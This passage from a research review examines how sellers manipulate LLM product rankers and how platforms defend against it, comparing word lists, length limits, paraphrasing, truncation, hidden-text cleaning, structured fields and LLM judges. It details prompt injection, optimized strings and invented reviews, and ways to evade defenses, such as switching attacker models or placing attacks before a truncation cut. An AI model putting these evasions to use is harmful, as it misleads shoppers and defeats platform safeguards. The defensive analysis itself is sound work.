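More specific patterns would cause fewer errors. The published examples of CORE's reasoning and review texts have similar headings, which take the reader from understanding a need to comparing features to making a purchase, and the hose's review has the same kind of headings. A filter that looks for this sequence would probably catch many texts that the published program writes and almost no honest listings. But it would detect one program's output rather than manipulation in general, and a seller could avoid it by asking the model to leave out the headings.

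### Searching for promotional words

Nimase and colleagues tested a list meant to catch sales language and direct appeals to the ranker. It has 24 single words, including "best", "ultimate" and "recommend", and 54 phrases, such as "top choice" and "number one". The software ignores capitalization and punctuation and flags a description if it contains any listed word or phrase, so there is no threshold to set. The table gives the share of edits the list flagged and the average normalized rank gain before and after filtering, with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker.

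| Edit | Flagged | Gain without filter | Residual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| Content Improvement | 74% | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| Trial-and-error search | 44% | 0.179 | 0.098 |
| Added citations | 42% | 0.098 | 0.053 |
| Added quotations | 40% | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| Added summary for an LLM reader | 39% | 0.079 | 0.048 |
| Persuasive text written in one attempt | 37% | 0.053 | 0.033 |
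| Authoritative tone | 31% | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| Added statistics | 19% | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings (30 targets) | 3% | 0.013 | 0.011 |

The word list, which takes almost no compute to run, removed 88% of the gain from Content Improvement, one of the strongest rewriting styles. It flagged 74% of the edits. If those had been picked at random, the remaining gain would have been about 0.033, so the flagged edits were more effective than average. Superlatives may themselves help raise a listing's rank, or they may be more common in the rewrites that changed the most.

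Added statistics were much harder to catch. The list flagged only 19% of these edits, and 0.071 of their 0.090 gain remained. An invented test result or percentage contains no promotional words, and honest listings are also full of numbers, so finding the false ones requires checking them against other information about the product. Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings also pass, because their random-looking fragments rarely include a listed word. But the list flagged 54% of the strings tuned for fluency and 21% of those tuned for readability, and neither kind kept any of its small gain. Stopping superlatives and every kind of string requires both a perplexity filter and a word list, and the two together would still miss most of the added statistics. A language-model judge catches some of the edits that the list misses.

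The prompt for the trial-and-error search banned six of the most suspicious words, including "best" and "top", but 44% of the resulting texts still triggered the list. The choice of model made a larger difference for texts written in one attempt. The list flagged 37% of them when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them, but an average of about 13% across the five datasets when Qwen2.5-14B wrote them from the same prompt. The rank gain was nearly the same, at 0.053 for Llama and 0.051 for Qwen. A seller could therefore avoid most of the detection by changing models, without knowing which words were on the list.

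### Why honest listings trigger word lists

The false-positive rate averaged 6% but varied widely between datasets. In the four product datasets, the list flagged between 0% and 4% of the original descriptions. In the mixed dataset it flagged 20%, because news, debate and web texts contain the listed words more often. These results suggest the list is better suited to a shop than to a search tool that covers the open web.

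But the product descriptions in those tests are short, and a longer text is more likely to contain a listed word. This may partly explain why pattern filters flagged 14% to 20% of honest texts in Yu and colleagues' tests, which used fuller Amazon listings, although the patterns were also different. One Amazon listing in Jin and colleagues' data, for a Breville air fryer, contains the phrase "to ensure fast and even heat distribution". "Ensure" is on Nimase and colleagues' list, so this ordinary phrase would be enough to flag the product.

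Harmless rewriting can also add telltale words. When GPT-4o mini rewrote descriptions with more technical terms, their average rank gain was only 0.02, but the word list flagged 21% of them. It also flagged 11% of the descriptions rewritten in simpler language, which gained nothing on average. A seller who uses a chatbot to improve a listing may add "optimal" or "ensure" without noticing. Banning individual words would catch many such sellers, so a platform would do better to treat a match as one signal among several.

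Yu and colleagues tried a more careful surface check that, unlike a fixed word list, needs the query and the competing listings. Their relevance detector checks whether search terms, specifications and phrases describing uses for the product are unusually dense compared with the other listings. It also measures how closely the listing resembles the query and checks for quality claims that contradict the product's star rating.

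The detector was designed to catch texts written to look relevant to everything, but it caught few of them. It flagged 16.7% of the 120 appended texts stuffed with search terms and none of the 120 that claimed the product suited every conceivable user. Together, the detector and the perplexity filter flagged only 0.33% of honest texts. The detector's threshold was strict, and a lower one would probably catch more stuffed listings, but Yu and colleagues did not measure how many honest listings it would flag.

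### When unusual length gives an attack away

The simplest detector in Yu and colleagues' tests, which flagged every text longer than 3,437 characters, worked almost as well as their own system. It caught 87.2% of the reasoning attacks and 80.2% of the review attacks, with 1.1% false positives and an AUROC of 0.988. It needs no language model and is easy to explain to sellers.

The length detector works because CORE adds so much text. Listings with a CORE attack had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest text. The program appends several sections of argument or review, even though its instructions specify a short review and concise revisions. The high AUROC therefore reflects this particular program's output and does not show that manipulated listings are generally long.

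Yu and colleagues checked this by comparing attacks with honest texts of similar length. In the shortest and longest groups within the range where the two overlap, the length detector's AUROC fell close to chance, between 0.55 and 0.58, while their language-model judge stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. The length detector had done well on the full set because few honest texts were as long as the attacks.

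Many other attacks would stay well under the limit. Nimase and colleagues' trial-and-error search adds at most 60 words, or roughly 360 characters, which would bring an honest description of median length to about 1,600 characters. The longest of the short promotional texts that Yu and colleagues requested, at 220 words, would bring the same description to about 2,600. A rewrite that replaces the original description may not make it longer, and a 20-token string adds less than an ordinary sentence.

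Lowering the length limit enough to catch a 60-word insertion would affect sellers of complicated products first. The short description in the Breville listing alone is well over 1,500 characters long, because it explains 13 cooking functions, the oven's capacity and its temperature controls. The lower limit would flag this listing and many others that use the space to inform buyers. A separate limit for each product category might reduce the problem, but none of the three groups tested this.

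A length limit can still weaken attacks by forcing attackers to write less. When Yu and colleagues shortened CORE's additions so that the attacked texts didn't exceed the length of honest ones, the length detector's AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.51, about chance, but the attacks also reached the top three much less often. A platform can get a similar effect without flagging anyone by limiting description length or passing only the beginning of each description to the ranker.

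## Does rewriting, shortening or cleaning every listing before ranking work?

Rewriting, shortening or cleaning every listing doesn't require the platform to find the manipulated ones first, so it needs no detection threshold, unlike a filter. In the strictest form of cleaning, the platform gives the LLM only fields such as price, capacity and star rating. Shoppers can still see the seller's original page. These treatments don't reveal who cheated, and they also change honest listings, some of which then rank lower.

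### What paraphrasing removes

The platform paraphrases listings by asking an LLM to restate each one neutrally, and the ranker receives only the restatement. Jain and colleagues proposed the same defense for chatbots, alongside their perplexity filter.

Paraphrasing should work best against optimized strings, because automated search picks them for their exact tokens and a model restating a description is unlikely to copy a jumble of half-words. Even a partial copy would probably have little effect, since these strings lose much of their power when only the surrounding prompt changes. But nobody has confirmed this in the main product test beds. Yu and colleagues used StealthRank's strings to test detection but did not paraphrase them.

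The effect of paraphrasing on instructions in a listing is harder to predict. A good paraphrase would leave out a sentence that tells the shopping assistant to name the seller's hose first, or would only report that the listing contains this instruction. But the paraphrasing model also reads the instruction and may follow it.

Paraphrasing removes the style of persuasive insertions more reliably than their content. A neutral version of the hose's review would lose the headings, the enthusiasm and the closing recommendation. But a faithful paraphrase would keep the false claim that a rival hose failed in the heat, because the paraphrasing model can't check it. The claim might even look more credible in plain prose. Paraphrasing has a similar limit with inflated listings. It changes "unequivocally compatible" to "compatible" and may reduce ten repetitions of a search term to one, but an invented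 test result or a claim to fit every vehicle can remain.

### What truncation removes

Truncation keeps the first part of each description, such as the first 500 characters, and discards the rest regardless of its meaning. It removes all four kinds of manipulation, but only when they come after the cutoff. It requires no model and takes almost no time.

Yu and colleagues tested paraphrasing and truncation on 240 CORE attacks, one reasoning text and one review for each of 120 Amazon searches. Without a defense, 105 of these attacks lifted their target into the top three from a lower rank. The researchers also tested both defenses on 51 successful rewrites of the kinds they consider manipulative, such as those that add statistics or use an authoritative tone. Neither defense flags attacks, so an attack counts as blocked here if its target no longer reaches the top three.

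| | No defense | Paraphrasing | Truncation to 500 characters | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets in the top three, 240 CORE attacks | 48.7% | 7.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Successful CORE attacks blocked, out of 105 | 0 | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| Successful rewrites blocked, out of 51 | 0 | 35 | 30 | 10 |
| Extra model calls to rank ten listings | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments stopped nearly all the CORE attacks. The gap between paraphrasing (7.9%, 95% CI 3.8% to 12.5%) and truncation (5.0%, 95% CI 1.7% to 9.2%) is small for a sample of this size, and the confidence intervals overlap.

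The detector blocked the same 104 attacks as truncation. Its figure of 0.4% is much lower because demotion also pushes down flagged listings that would have ranked well anyway. Across all the Amazon searches, 7.1% of targets were in the top three with their original text, and paraphrasing and truncation brought attacked targets back to about that level. Truncation left 12 targets in the top three, and only one of them was there because of an attack.

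This difference affects a seller's incentive to cheat. Under paraphrasing or truncation, a seller loses almost nothing when an attack fails and can keep trying new texts. Under demotion, a failed attempt brings a heavy penalty because the listing drops in the ranking.

The success of paraphrasing is a little surprising, because a faithful restatement should keep most of an invented review's claims. The ranker may respond less to the claims than to the headings, the guided comparison and the verdict. Paraphrasing may also help by shortening the text, since CORE attacks make a listing several times longer and a model may restate it much more briefly. Yu and colleagues did not separate the effect of neutral wording from that of length, or check which false claims survived.

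### Why the rewrites are weaker evidence

The two treatments blocked 35 and 30 of the 51 successful rewrites, while the detector blocked 10. Most of this gap comes from three styles that the detector rarely flags: an authoritative tone, added statistics and keyword stuffing. An advantage of treating all listings alike is that paraphrasing can flatten a confident tone without a detector first having to flag it as manipulative.

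But many of these rewrites may have succeeded by luck. The researchers applied five manipulative styles to 480 listings each, so the 51 successes come from 2,400 attempts. The authoritative style moved 12 targets into the top three, but the total number of targets there rose by only about three, so about nine others must have dropped out after the same kind of rewrite. Small changes in wording seem to move products both into and out of the top three. If a researcher selects the cases that happened to move up and then changes all ten texts again, some will fall back whatever the change was.

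The legitimate rewrites support this reading. Another 44 rewrites had reached the top three after changes that Yu and colleagues consider harmless, such as simpler language. Paraphrasing pushed out 68% of these, compared with 69% of the manipulative rewrites. Truncation pushed out 57% of the legitimate rewrites and 59% of the manipulative ones. One could test this reading by paraphrasing only the nine competing listings, or by rewording the target while keeping its tone. If the target still fell as often, neutral wording would not be the reason.

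### If the seller puts the attack first

Truncation did so well largely because Jin and colleagues' program puts the attack after the seller's own description. That description is usually well over 500 characters long, so the cut usually removed the whole attack.

A seller who knows that listings are truncated can put the attack at the beginning. Truncation would then keep the attack and discard the seller's original description. It would also remove much of the information in honest rivals' listings. Yu and colleagues did not test this attack placement.

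The seller would need a shorter text that begins with its conclusion, because moving an existing attack to the front would not be enough. The first 500 characters of the hose's review, for example, explain why a good hose matters and what the invented buyer was looking for. The review names the winning hose only after that, so the ranker would not see the recommendation.

Shortened attack texts are probably weaker. When Yu and colleagues cut CORE attacks to the length of honest listings, the share that reached the top three on the same searches fell from 50.6% to between 17.5% and 19%. In the version with 17.5% success, the attack took up 90% of the available space, and a 500-character limit would leave less than half that space. But software had cut these attacks off mechanically, and a seller who wrote for the limit could fit in a complete argument.

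Other results show that short attack texts can work. Trial-and-error search, the most effective attack Nimase and colleagues tested, adds text short enough to fit within 500 characters. The attack put that text at the end, where a cut could remove it, but one of their stronger rewriting styles puts a summary for an LLM reader before the description. Their ranker received every text in full, so neither result measures truncation directly. Together, though, they suggest that a well-prepared seller could still attack effectively if listings were cut at 500 characters.

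A single added sentence can also change which product a model chooses. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave shopping models a choice between two closely matched pairs of headphones or two closely matched coffee machines. They added one sentence to one product's description, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With six kinds of added sentence, the model chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The price increases that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the upper end, a $100 pair of headphones could cost about $121 and still be chosen half the time. One tested sentence, which calls the product a best-seller chosen by more than 10,000 customers, has 56 characters, so several like it would fit before the cut.

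Paraphrasing might not remove these advantages either. Buecheler and colleagues compared "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with the equivalent statement that one in ten buyers returns the product, and the positive wording earned one of the largest premiums in the study. A faithful paraphrase could use either version, so the paraphrasing model's choice could itself affect the ranking. To avoid this, the platform would have to tell the model to express such facts the same way for every product.

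### Removing text that shoppers cannot see

Cleaning can leave the seller's wording intact and remove only what does not belong in a product description. Instructions hidden from shoppers are the simplest to remove. A program reads the page's code and deletes invisible or off-screen elements. It can also delete invisible zero-width characters and convert typographic variants of letters to their ordinary forms. Platforms can also prohibit hidden text, but software can remove it without waiting for a report.

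In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured both steps on 6,200 pages written in the style of social media, with instructions embedded in several places. They retrieved pages in response to a query, had an open model write an answer, and recorded how often the model followed an embedded instruction. The study did not use product listings or measure rank.

| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Code cleaned | Characters normalized |
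|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text placed off-screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% |

Cleaning the code made LLMs much less likely to follow instructions in hidden elements, off-screen text and image descriptions, while normalizing the characters weakened attacks that used zero-width characters. Neither step did much against instructions in screen-reader labels, although these attacks were weak to begin with. Normalization would not stop an optimized string made of ordinary letters and punctuation.

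Some instructions got through, probably because about half of the pages contained visible instructions and the cleaner is meant to remove only hidden text. When Guo and Wei added a rule that every sentence in the answer must cite a retrieved passage, the combined defenses reduced the average rate at which the instructions were followed to 4.7%. Visible instructions accounted for 49% of the remaining failures.

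Cleaning the code also reduced the attack success rate on 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forums, from 22.7% to 12.0%. With instructions that the researchers had adapted to be more effective, the rate fell from 28.9% to 15.8%. Cleaning removed nearly the same proportion of successes in both cases, so the adapted instructions seem to have been stronger in general rather than especially good at evading the cleaner.

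These steps add little time. Cleaning the code added a median of 31 milliseconds to a process that took about a second, and normalization added 5. A shop that hosts its own listings could do even better by accepting only plain-text descriptions, so that sellers have no page code to hide anything in. A search tool that reads the open web can't impose this restriction.

### Removing visible instructions

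To find a visible instruction, a defender has to judge what the text is for. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes the task as removing injected instructions while keeping as much relevant material as possible. The defender does not know where an instruction might be and cannot rely on formatting to reveal it.

Two cleaning tools performed very differently in *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), which tested 17 kinds of embedded instruction on six models. The test used passages for question answering rather than product listings. One tool used a trained classifier to delete suspicious segments. The models still followed 22.0% of the instructions after this cleaning, and the text kept 93.0% of its legitimate characters. The other tool, PromptArmor, has an LLM identify the instruction and then deletes the matching text. With PromptArmor, the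 models still followed 66.3% of the instructions. A platform that asks a model to find and remove instructions may therefore leave most of them in place.

The lost 7% of legitimate characters probably came from technical text that the classifier mistook for instructions. Product listings could cause many such mistakes because they are full of harmless commands. A hose listing, for example, may include "let the engine cool" or "check the part number". Deleting these sentences removes useful information, but keeping every command addressed to a buyer could let through a malicious instruction phrased as advice.

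The cleaner in *CausalArmor* (2026) has a broader task. Its prompt tells an LLM to delete instructions and hidden text and return only factual data relevant to the user's request. For a shopping query, this would resemble paraphrasing, since the LLM might also discard the story in an invented review. It would have the same weakness with false claims, because they look like relevant facts.

The narrower kind of cleaning, which removes only instructions, would pass persuasive insertions and inflated claims to the ranker with little or no change, even if it caught every instruction. Apart from its closing recommendation, the hose's review consists of statements about products, and inflated claims contain no commands.

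### Ranking from structured fields

A platform can avoid having to recognize bad sentences by giving the ranker structured fields instead of prose. These might include each product's price, capacity, dimensions and star rating, along with choices from fixed lists, such as material or colour. A number cannot contain an instruction, an optimized string or a customer's story. A fixed format also prevents sellers from choosing the more flattering way to express a return rate.

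A search of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no measurement of an LLM ranker that reads only such fields, and none of text cleaning on product listings. The closest result is for a shopping agent (a program that searches a shop, opens product pages and buys something for the user) that received reviews as numbers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a product recommender that summarizes reviews, and notes that an attacker could plant instructions in a review to promote one product or discredit others.

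Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, divided the agent's work between two models. The first reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The second model chooses what to click and buy. From the reviews, it receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews. An instruction in a review can therefore affect the first model's scores, but it can't reach the second model as a command.

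The researchers tested this design with GPT-4o in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. Their attack took the product that the agent would normally choose and added a false warning to one of its reviews, telling the agent to leave the page. This made the undefended agent switch to another product in 31.7% of cases. When reviews were reduced to scores, the attack never worked. The agent fully satisfied the shopper's request in 22.4% of 500 tasks with the defense, compared with 21.8% without it, so the defense caused no measurable loss.

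We can learn little from that last result about how much useful information the review text contained. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write them. The tasks reward the agent for meeting attribute and price requirements, which it can usually check elsewhere on the page. A real reviewer might report that a coffee machine leaks after a month, and two scores would not convey this. Replacing prose with fields can hurt performance when the task requires details from the prose. In a different test, the researchers reduced software bug reports to categories and locations in the code, and the share of bugs that an agent fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%.

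The shopping defense also covers only part of a listing, and the second model still reads the rest of the product page as text, including the description. CORE appends its invented reviews to that description, so they would reach the model unchanged. The researchers' attack tried to steer the agent away from a product, whereas sellers who manipulate rankings usually want to promote one.

A fake review praising the hose could still earn it a 10 for support without containing any instruction, and the researchers explicitly say their method does not prevent this kind of deception. Using the median limits the damage from a single review. If a product has ten reviews with support scores around 6, adding one with a score of 10 hardly changes the median. A seller would need to write about as many reviews as there are genuine ones to control it, which is easy for a new product with two reviews and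 hard for one with thousands.

A full system of structured fields would also have to handle product names, since sellers write them and the ranker needs some way to identify each product. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing only an item's title raised its exposure in LLM-based recommendations. A platform could replace names with neutral labels during ranking and restore them afterwards, which would also remove the influence of familiar brands. But some shoppers search for a particular brand or model number, so the platform would need separate fields for these, preferably filled from a manufacturer's catalogue.

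Sellers can also exaggerate in the fields, for example by entering too high a capacity or marking a hose as compatible with every car on the list. The platform would still have to verify those values, but it could compare them directly with a parts catalogue or other sellers' entries for the same product.

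## Can a language-model judge tell a manipulated listing from an honest one?

A platform that wants to keep using sellers' prose for ranking without rewriting all of it can give each listing to an LLM judge, a model that rates how manipulative the text is. A judge can respond to what a sentence means, so it should catch fluent sales arguments that perplexity filters and word lists miss.

The results depend heavily on the question the judge answers. Yu and colleagues tested an LLM safety classifier, which checks whether a text is harmful, on the CORE attacks. It flagged 0.2% of the reasoning texts and 0.3% of the reviews, since a recommendation for a car part contains nothing dangerous. When they asked the same model about persuasion instead, it caught about 93% of the attacks.

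### Five persuasion devices

The main part of SCI-Defense is a judge that scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices. Yu and colleagues drew the devices from research on advertising, propaganda, fake reviews and manipulative web design. For each device, the judge's prompt contrasts an ordinary use with a manipulative one.

| Device | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | one certification, stated plainly | a pile of certifications and expert endorsements |
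| Social proof | a star rating with the number of reviews | claims that everyone is buying the product |
| Scarcity and urgency | a shipping time | pressure to order before stock runs out |
| Comparative claims | a neutral comparison of specifications | running down a named or implied rival |
| Narrative purposiveness | a description of features | step-by-step reasoning that leads to choosing the product |

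The judge doesn't check whether a claim is true or relevant to the search. Yu and colleagues left these checks out because honest listings are full of specifications, compatible models and suggested uses. Without the shopper's query and the rest of the catalogue, a judge has little basis for deciding which of these are exaggerated, and checking them would flag many honest sellers.

### From five scores to one decision

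A program combines the five scores s1, …, s5 into a single score S:

S = max( w1s1 + … + w5s5 , b(m) )

The weights w are 0.25 for authority, 0.15 for scarcity and urgency, and 0.20 for each of the other three devices. The letter m stands for the highest of the five scores, and b(m) is a boost for texts that use one device forcefully:

b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise

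The program flags a listing if S is at least 0.55. The judge gave the hose's listing 0.9 for narrative purposiveness, 0.8 for comparative claims and 0 for the other three devices. The weighted sum is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.34, well below the threshold. But the boost is 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.65) = 0.65, so the program flags it.

If the highest score had been 0.7, the boost would have been 0.53 and the listing would have passed. A highest score of 0.8 gives a boost of 0.59, enough for a flag. Since the judge scores in steps of 0.1, the formula almost always flags a listing if any device scores at least 0.8 and passes it otherwise. At least one device reached 0.8 in 92.9% of the CORE attacks and in 0.89% of the honest texts.

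The exact weights therefore hardly matter. Yu and colleagues tried 200 random sets of weights at the same threshold, and recall never fell below the original result, but it dropped to between 4% and 5% when they removed the boost. But relying on the strongest device lets a seller use several devices fairly strongly and still pass. A listing that scores 0.7 each for authority, comparative claims and narrative purposiveness has a weighted sum of 0.455 and a boost of 0.53, both below the threshold.

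SCI-Defense runs the windowed perplexity filter and the relevance detector alongside the judge, and it demotes a listing that exceeds the threshold on any of the three checks. It also records which check flagged the listing, along with the judge's five scores. The platform could then tell the hose's seller that the listing scored 0.9 for guided reasoning and 0.8 for attacks on competitors, and the seller could dispute those points.

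### Results on products and web pages

At this threshold, SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the reviews, with 1.2% false positives. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. The share of all attacked targets in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%. Without the judge, the other two checks caught only 1.2% of the reasoning attacks and 2.3% of the reviews.

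These averages combine strong results on products with much weaker ones on web passages. On Amazon listings, the system caught 97.5% of the reasoning attacks and all of the review attacks. On web passages, it caught 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks. The web attacks made up a sixth of the test but accounted for 70 of the 82 misses.

The missed attacks scored lower on the features the judge uses to detect manipulation. They averaged 0.17 for comparative claims and 0.57 for narrative purposiveness, compared with 0.69 and 0.82 across all attacks. A passage that answers a legal or medical question usually has no rival product to criticize, so an LLM promoting it may write something closer to an ordinary explanation.

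The judge still gave most manipulated web passages higher scores than honest ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.962 in each of the six subject areas. It flagged only 0.4% of the honest web passages, compared with 1.4% of the honest Amazon listings, so a search tool could probably use a lower threshold for web pages. Yu and colleagues also tested a threshold of 0.45 on the full set, which in effect lowers the required score for the strongest device from 0.8 to 0.7. This caught 55% of the previously missed attacks and raised the false-positive rate to 2.5%. The judge's scores are so coarse that few settings are available between these two.

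The web results are also less certain than the product results because only 30 web attacks lifted a target into the top three.

Yu and colleagues say the system is in production at TopCited.ai, which is also among their affiliations, so its use there is not an independent endorsement.

### Which devices matter

To find out how much each device contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time and repeated the test with the same threshold.

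| Device removed | Reasoning attacks caught | Reviews caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.20% |
| Authority | 89.6% | 96.2% | 0.50% |
| Social proof | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.20% |
| Scarcity and urgency | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.27% |
| Comparative claims | 76.9% | 94.6% | 1.20% |
| Narrative purposiveness | 58.7% | 40.1% | 1.08% |

Narrative purposiveness mattered most, especially for the reviews. Removing comparative claims mainly hurt detection of reasoning attacks. The other three devices did not affect recall on CORE attacks. Authority caused about 40 of the roughly 69 false positives, perhaps because honest sellers also list several certifications or endorsements together.

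Yu and colleagues kept these three devices because other attacks might use them. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini wrote 120 texts with invented certifications and endorsements and another 120 with invented ratings and popularity claims. The system flagged all 240. The researchers didn't repeat that test with individual devices removed, so it is unclear whether all three are needed.

Yu and colleagues cite the CORE paper as one source for the two most useful devices, comparative claims and narrative purposiveness. The prompt's example of a high narrative score is a series of steps ending in a verdict, much like CORE's reasoning texts. This gave the judge some advantage on the main test. That is no problem for a platform whose sellers use CORE, but results on other kinds of manipulation are a better guide to how the judge would handle a new kind.

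### Manipulation without a forceful argument

The two sets of 120 texts came from a group of six attacks. In each attack, GPT-4o mini wrote a short promotional text in a particular style, and a program appended it to the target's listing. Yu and colleagues used the same thresholds as in the main test.

| Style of the added text | Flagged | Searches where the target's rank improved |
|---|---|---|
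| Invented certifications and endorsements | 100% | 19.2% |
| Invented ratings and popularity | 100% | 20.8% |
| Exaggerated specifications | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Gentle blend of several devices | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| Repeated search terms | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claims to suit every use | 0.8% | 17.5% |

The attacks that passed were about as effective as those the system caught. The system missed most attacks that repeated search terms, which was the most effective style, and two thirds of the flags on those attacks came from the relevance detector rather than the judge. All six attacks were much weaker than CORE.

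The judge flagged only one of the 120 listings that name every conceivable user and vehicle, because that style uses none of the five devices. Relying on the strongest device also works poorly on the gentle blends, because most of them scored below 0.8 on every device. Their instructions specified mild authority, understated social proof and light guidance toward the product.

The exaggerated specifications are more worrying, because more than two thirds of the texts written under instructions to state implausible performance figures as facts passed. A false figure in a plain sentence looks like the factual prose that the judge is instructed to score low.

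The rewriting styles gave a similar result. Invented expert quotations raised the average authority score by 0.64 and the narrative score by 0.43 compared with the original descriptions, and the system flagged 69.8% of the descriptions rewritten this way. Added statistics raised the social-proof score by 0.27, and the system flagged 2.7%. A confident tone raised the authority score by only 0.06, and the system flagged 2.1%. Yu and colleagues had written down before the experiment that they expected the system to detect both statistics and a confident tone, and they report that they were wrong.

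The judge also flagged none of the 1,776 optimized strings that StealthRank's developers had released, because they contain no persuasion for it to score.

### Would another judge reach the same verdict?

Because GPT-4o mini was used for every role in the main experiment, Yu and colleagues also gave 720 of the texts to the larger GPT-4o with the same judging prompt. The two models agreed on 98.9% of the flags. They agreed much less on how manipulative each attack was, with a rank correlation of 0.39 (1 would mean the same order). Both models come from OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't rule out that models from one developer recognize each other's writing.

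The wording of the prompt mattered more than the size of the model. On 180 texts about car parts, repeating the same prompt gave almost identical scores. When the researchers reworded the prompt, only 71.7% of the texts received the same decision in all five scorings. The sample included attacks, many of which normally score just above the threshold, so decisions on honest listings are probably more stable. A platform would still need to recheck its false-positive rate after even a small edit to the prompt.

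Nimase and colleagues provide a more independent comparison. They asked Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, one yes-or-no question: whether a description is manipulative toward a ranking system. The prompt gave three examples of manipulation: appeals to the AI, garbled text, and exaggerated claims that do not inform a buyer. The score was the probability the model assigned to "Yes" compared with "No". They set the threshold so that the judge flagged 6% of the original descriptions.

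Both groups tested eight of the same rewriting styles. The table compares the four that Yu and colleagues consider manipulative.

| Rewrite | Yu and colleagues: flagged | AUROC | Nimase and colleagues: flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 69.8% | 0.975 | 76% | 0.98 |
| Added citations | 12.7% | 0.952 | 63% | 0.93 |
| Added statistics | 2.7% | 0.748 | 74% | 0.96 |
| Authoritative tone | 2.1% | 0.690 | 10% | 0.72 |

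For citations, the two judges separated rewrites from originals about equally well, so the gap between 12.7% and 63% comes mostly from the stricter threshold in SCI-Defense. The threshold doesn't explain the gap for statistics, where the AUROC values are far apart. The yes-or-no question may let the Qwen judge flag a suspicious number, while the five-device prompt has no category for one. Nimase and colleagues also used much shorter descriptions, in which an added figure stands out more. Nobody has run both prompts on the same texts, so the cause remains uncertain.

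The broader question also helped with optimized strings. The Qwen judge, whose prompt explicitly mentions garbled text, flagged every string from Kumar and Lakkaraju's method and from Nimase and colleagues' StealthRank, as well as 55% of the strings with a readability term. But the judge returns only a single probability, so the seller can't tell why it flagged a listing. SCI-Defense's five scores point to a specific device.

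Both judges missed rewrites that used an authoritative tone. In Nimase and colleagues' test, one such rewrite changed a plain blender description to call the blender "the ultimate choice" for demanding families. It kept the facts much the same and only made the adjectives stronger. Many honest sellers write like this, so a judge could catch more of these rewrites only by also flagging a lot of ordinary copywriting.

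The Qwen judge's results also depended on which model the attacker used. It flagged 60% of the texts from trial-and-error search when Llama-3.1-8B wrote them, but only 22% when Qwen2.5-14B did, although the average rank gains were almost the same (0.179 and 0.177). Qwen2.5-14B was also the judge, so the judge did worse on its own model's writing, which is the opposite of the concern about SCI-Defense. This single comparison can't show whether using the same model caused the difference, because Qwen2.5-14B is also the larger attacker and may simply write more natural product copy.

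### Combining the judge with a word list

The Qwen judge catches different edits from Nimase and colleagues' list of promotional words, so a platform might flag a listing when either filter flags it. The table shows the average normalized rank gain that attackers keep. The judge alone flagged 6% of the original descriptions, and adding the word list raised that to 10%.

| Edit | Flagged by judge | Gain without filter | Residual gain, judge | Residual gain, either filter |
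|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotations | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Added statistics | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Added citations | 63% | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Content Improvement | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added summary for an LLM reader | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.046 |
| Persuasive text written in one attempt | 15% | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Authoritative tone | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
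| Trial-and-error search, Llama attacker | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Trial-and-error search, Qwen attacker | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.081 |

The judge removed most of the gain from added statistics, which the word list mostly missed. The word list removed most of the gain from Content Improvement, where the judge was weak. With both filters, no rewriting style kept an average gain above 0.046, or about 0.4 places in a list of ten.

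Rewrites in an authoritative tone and summaries written for an LLM reader still kept more than half of their gain. Trial-and-error search with the Qwen attacker kept 0.081. Without a filter, it moved 22% of its targets to first place. With texts that neither filter flagged, it still moved 11.4% of all targets there. None of these attackers had information about the judge, and an attacker who tests texts against it could probably do better.

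The combined filter added protection, but it also flagged between 2.5% and 13.3% of the original, honest descriptions in the four product datasets, and 20% in the mixed dataset.

### Teaching a judge from its mistakes

Examples of past manipulation can help a judge that misses too many manipulated listings. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recommendation systems, which suggest items based on a user's past behaviour instead of a search query. The main attacks changed the titles of musical instruments on Amazon and the names of businesses on Yelp. Some introduced typos, stray punctuation or synonyms, while others added positive words or had ChatGPT rewrite the whole title. The test included only edits that had succeeded in promoting the item.

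GuardAgent starts with a few rules written by an LLM. During training, a model gets an honest title and a manipulated one and has to pick out which is manipulated. After three mistakes, an LLM compares the titles in the failed cases and revises the rules. GPT-5 then judges each new title using the final rules and the three most similar titles from the training data, each labelled as honest or manipulated.

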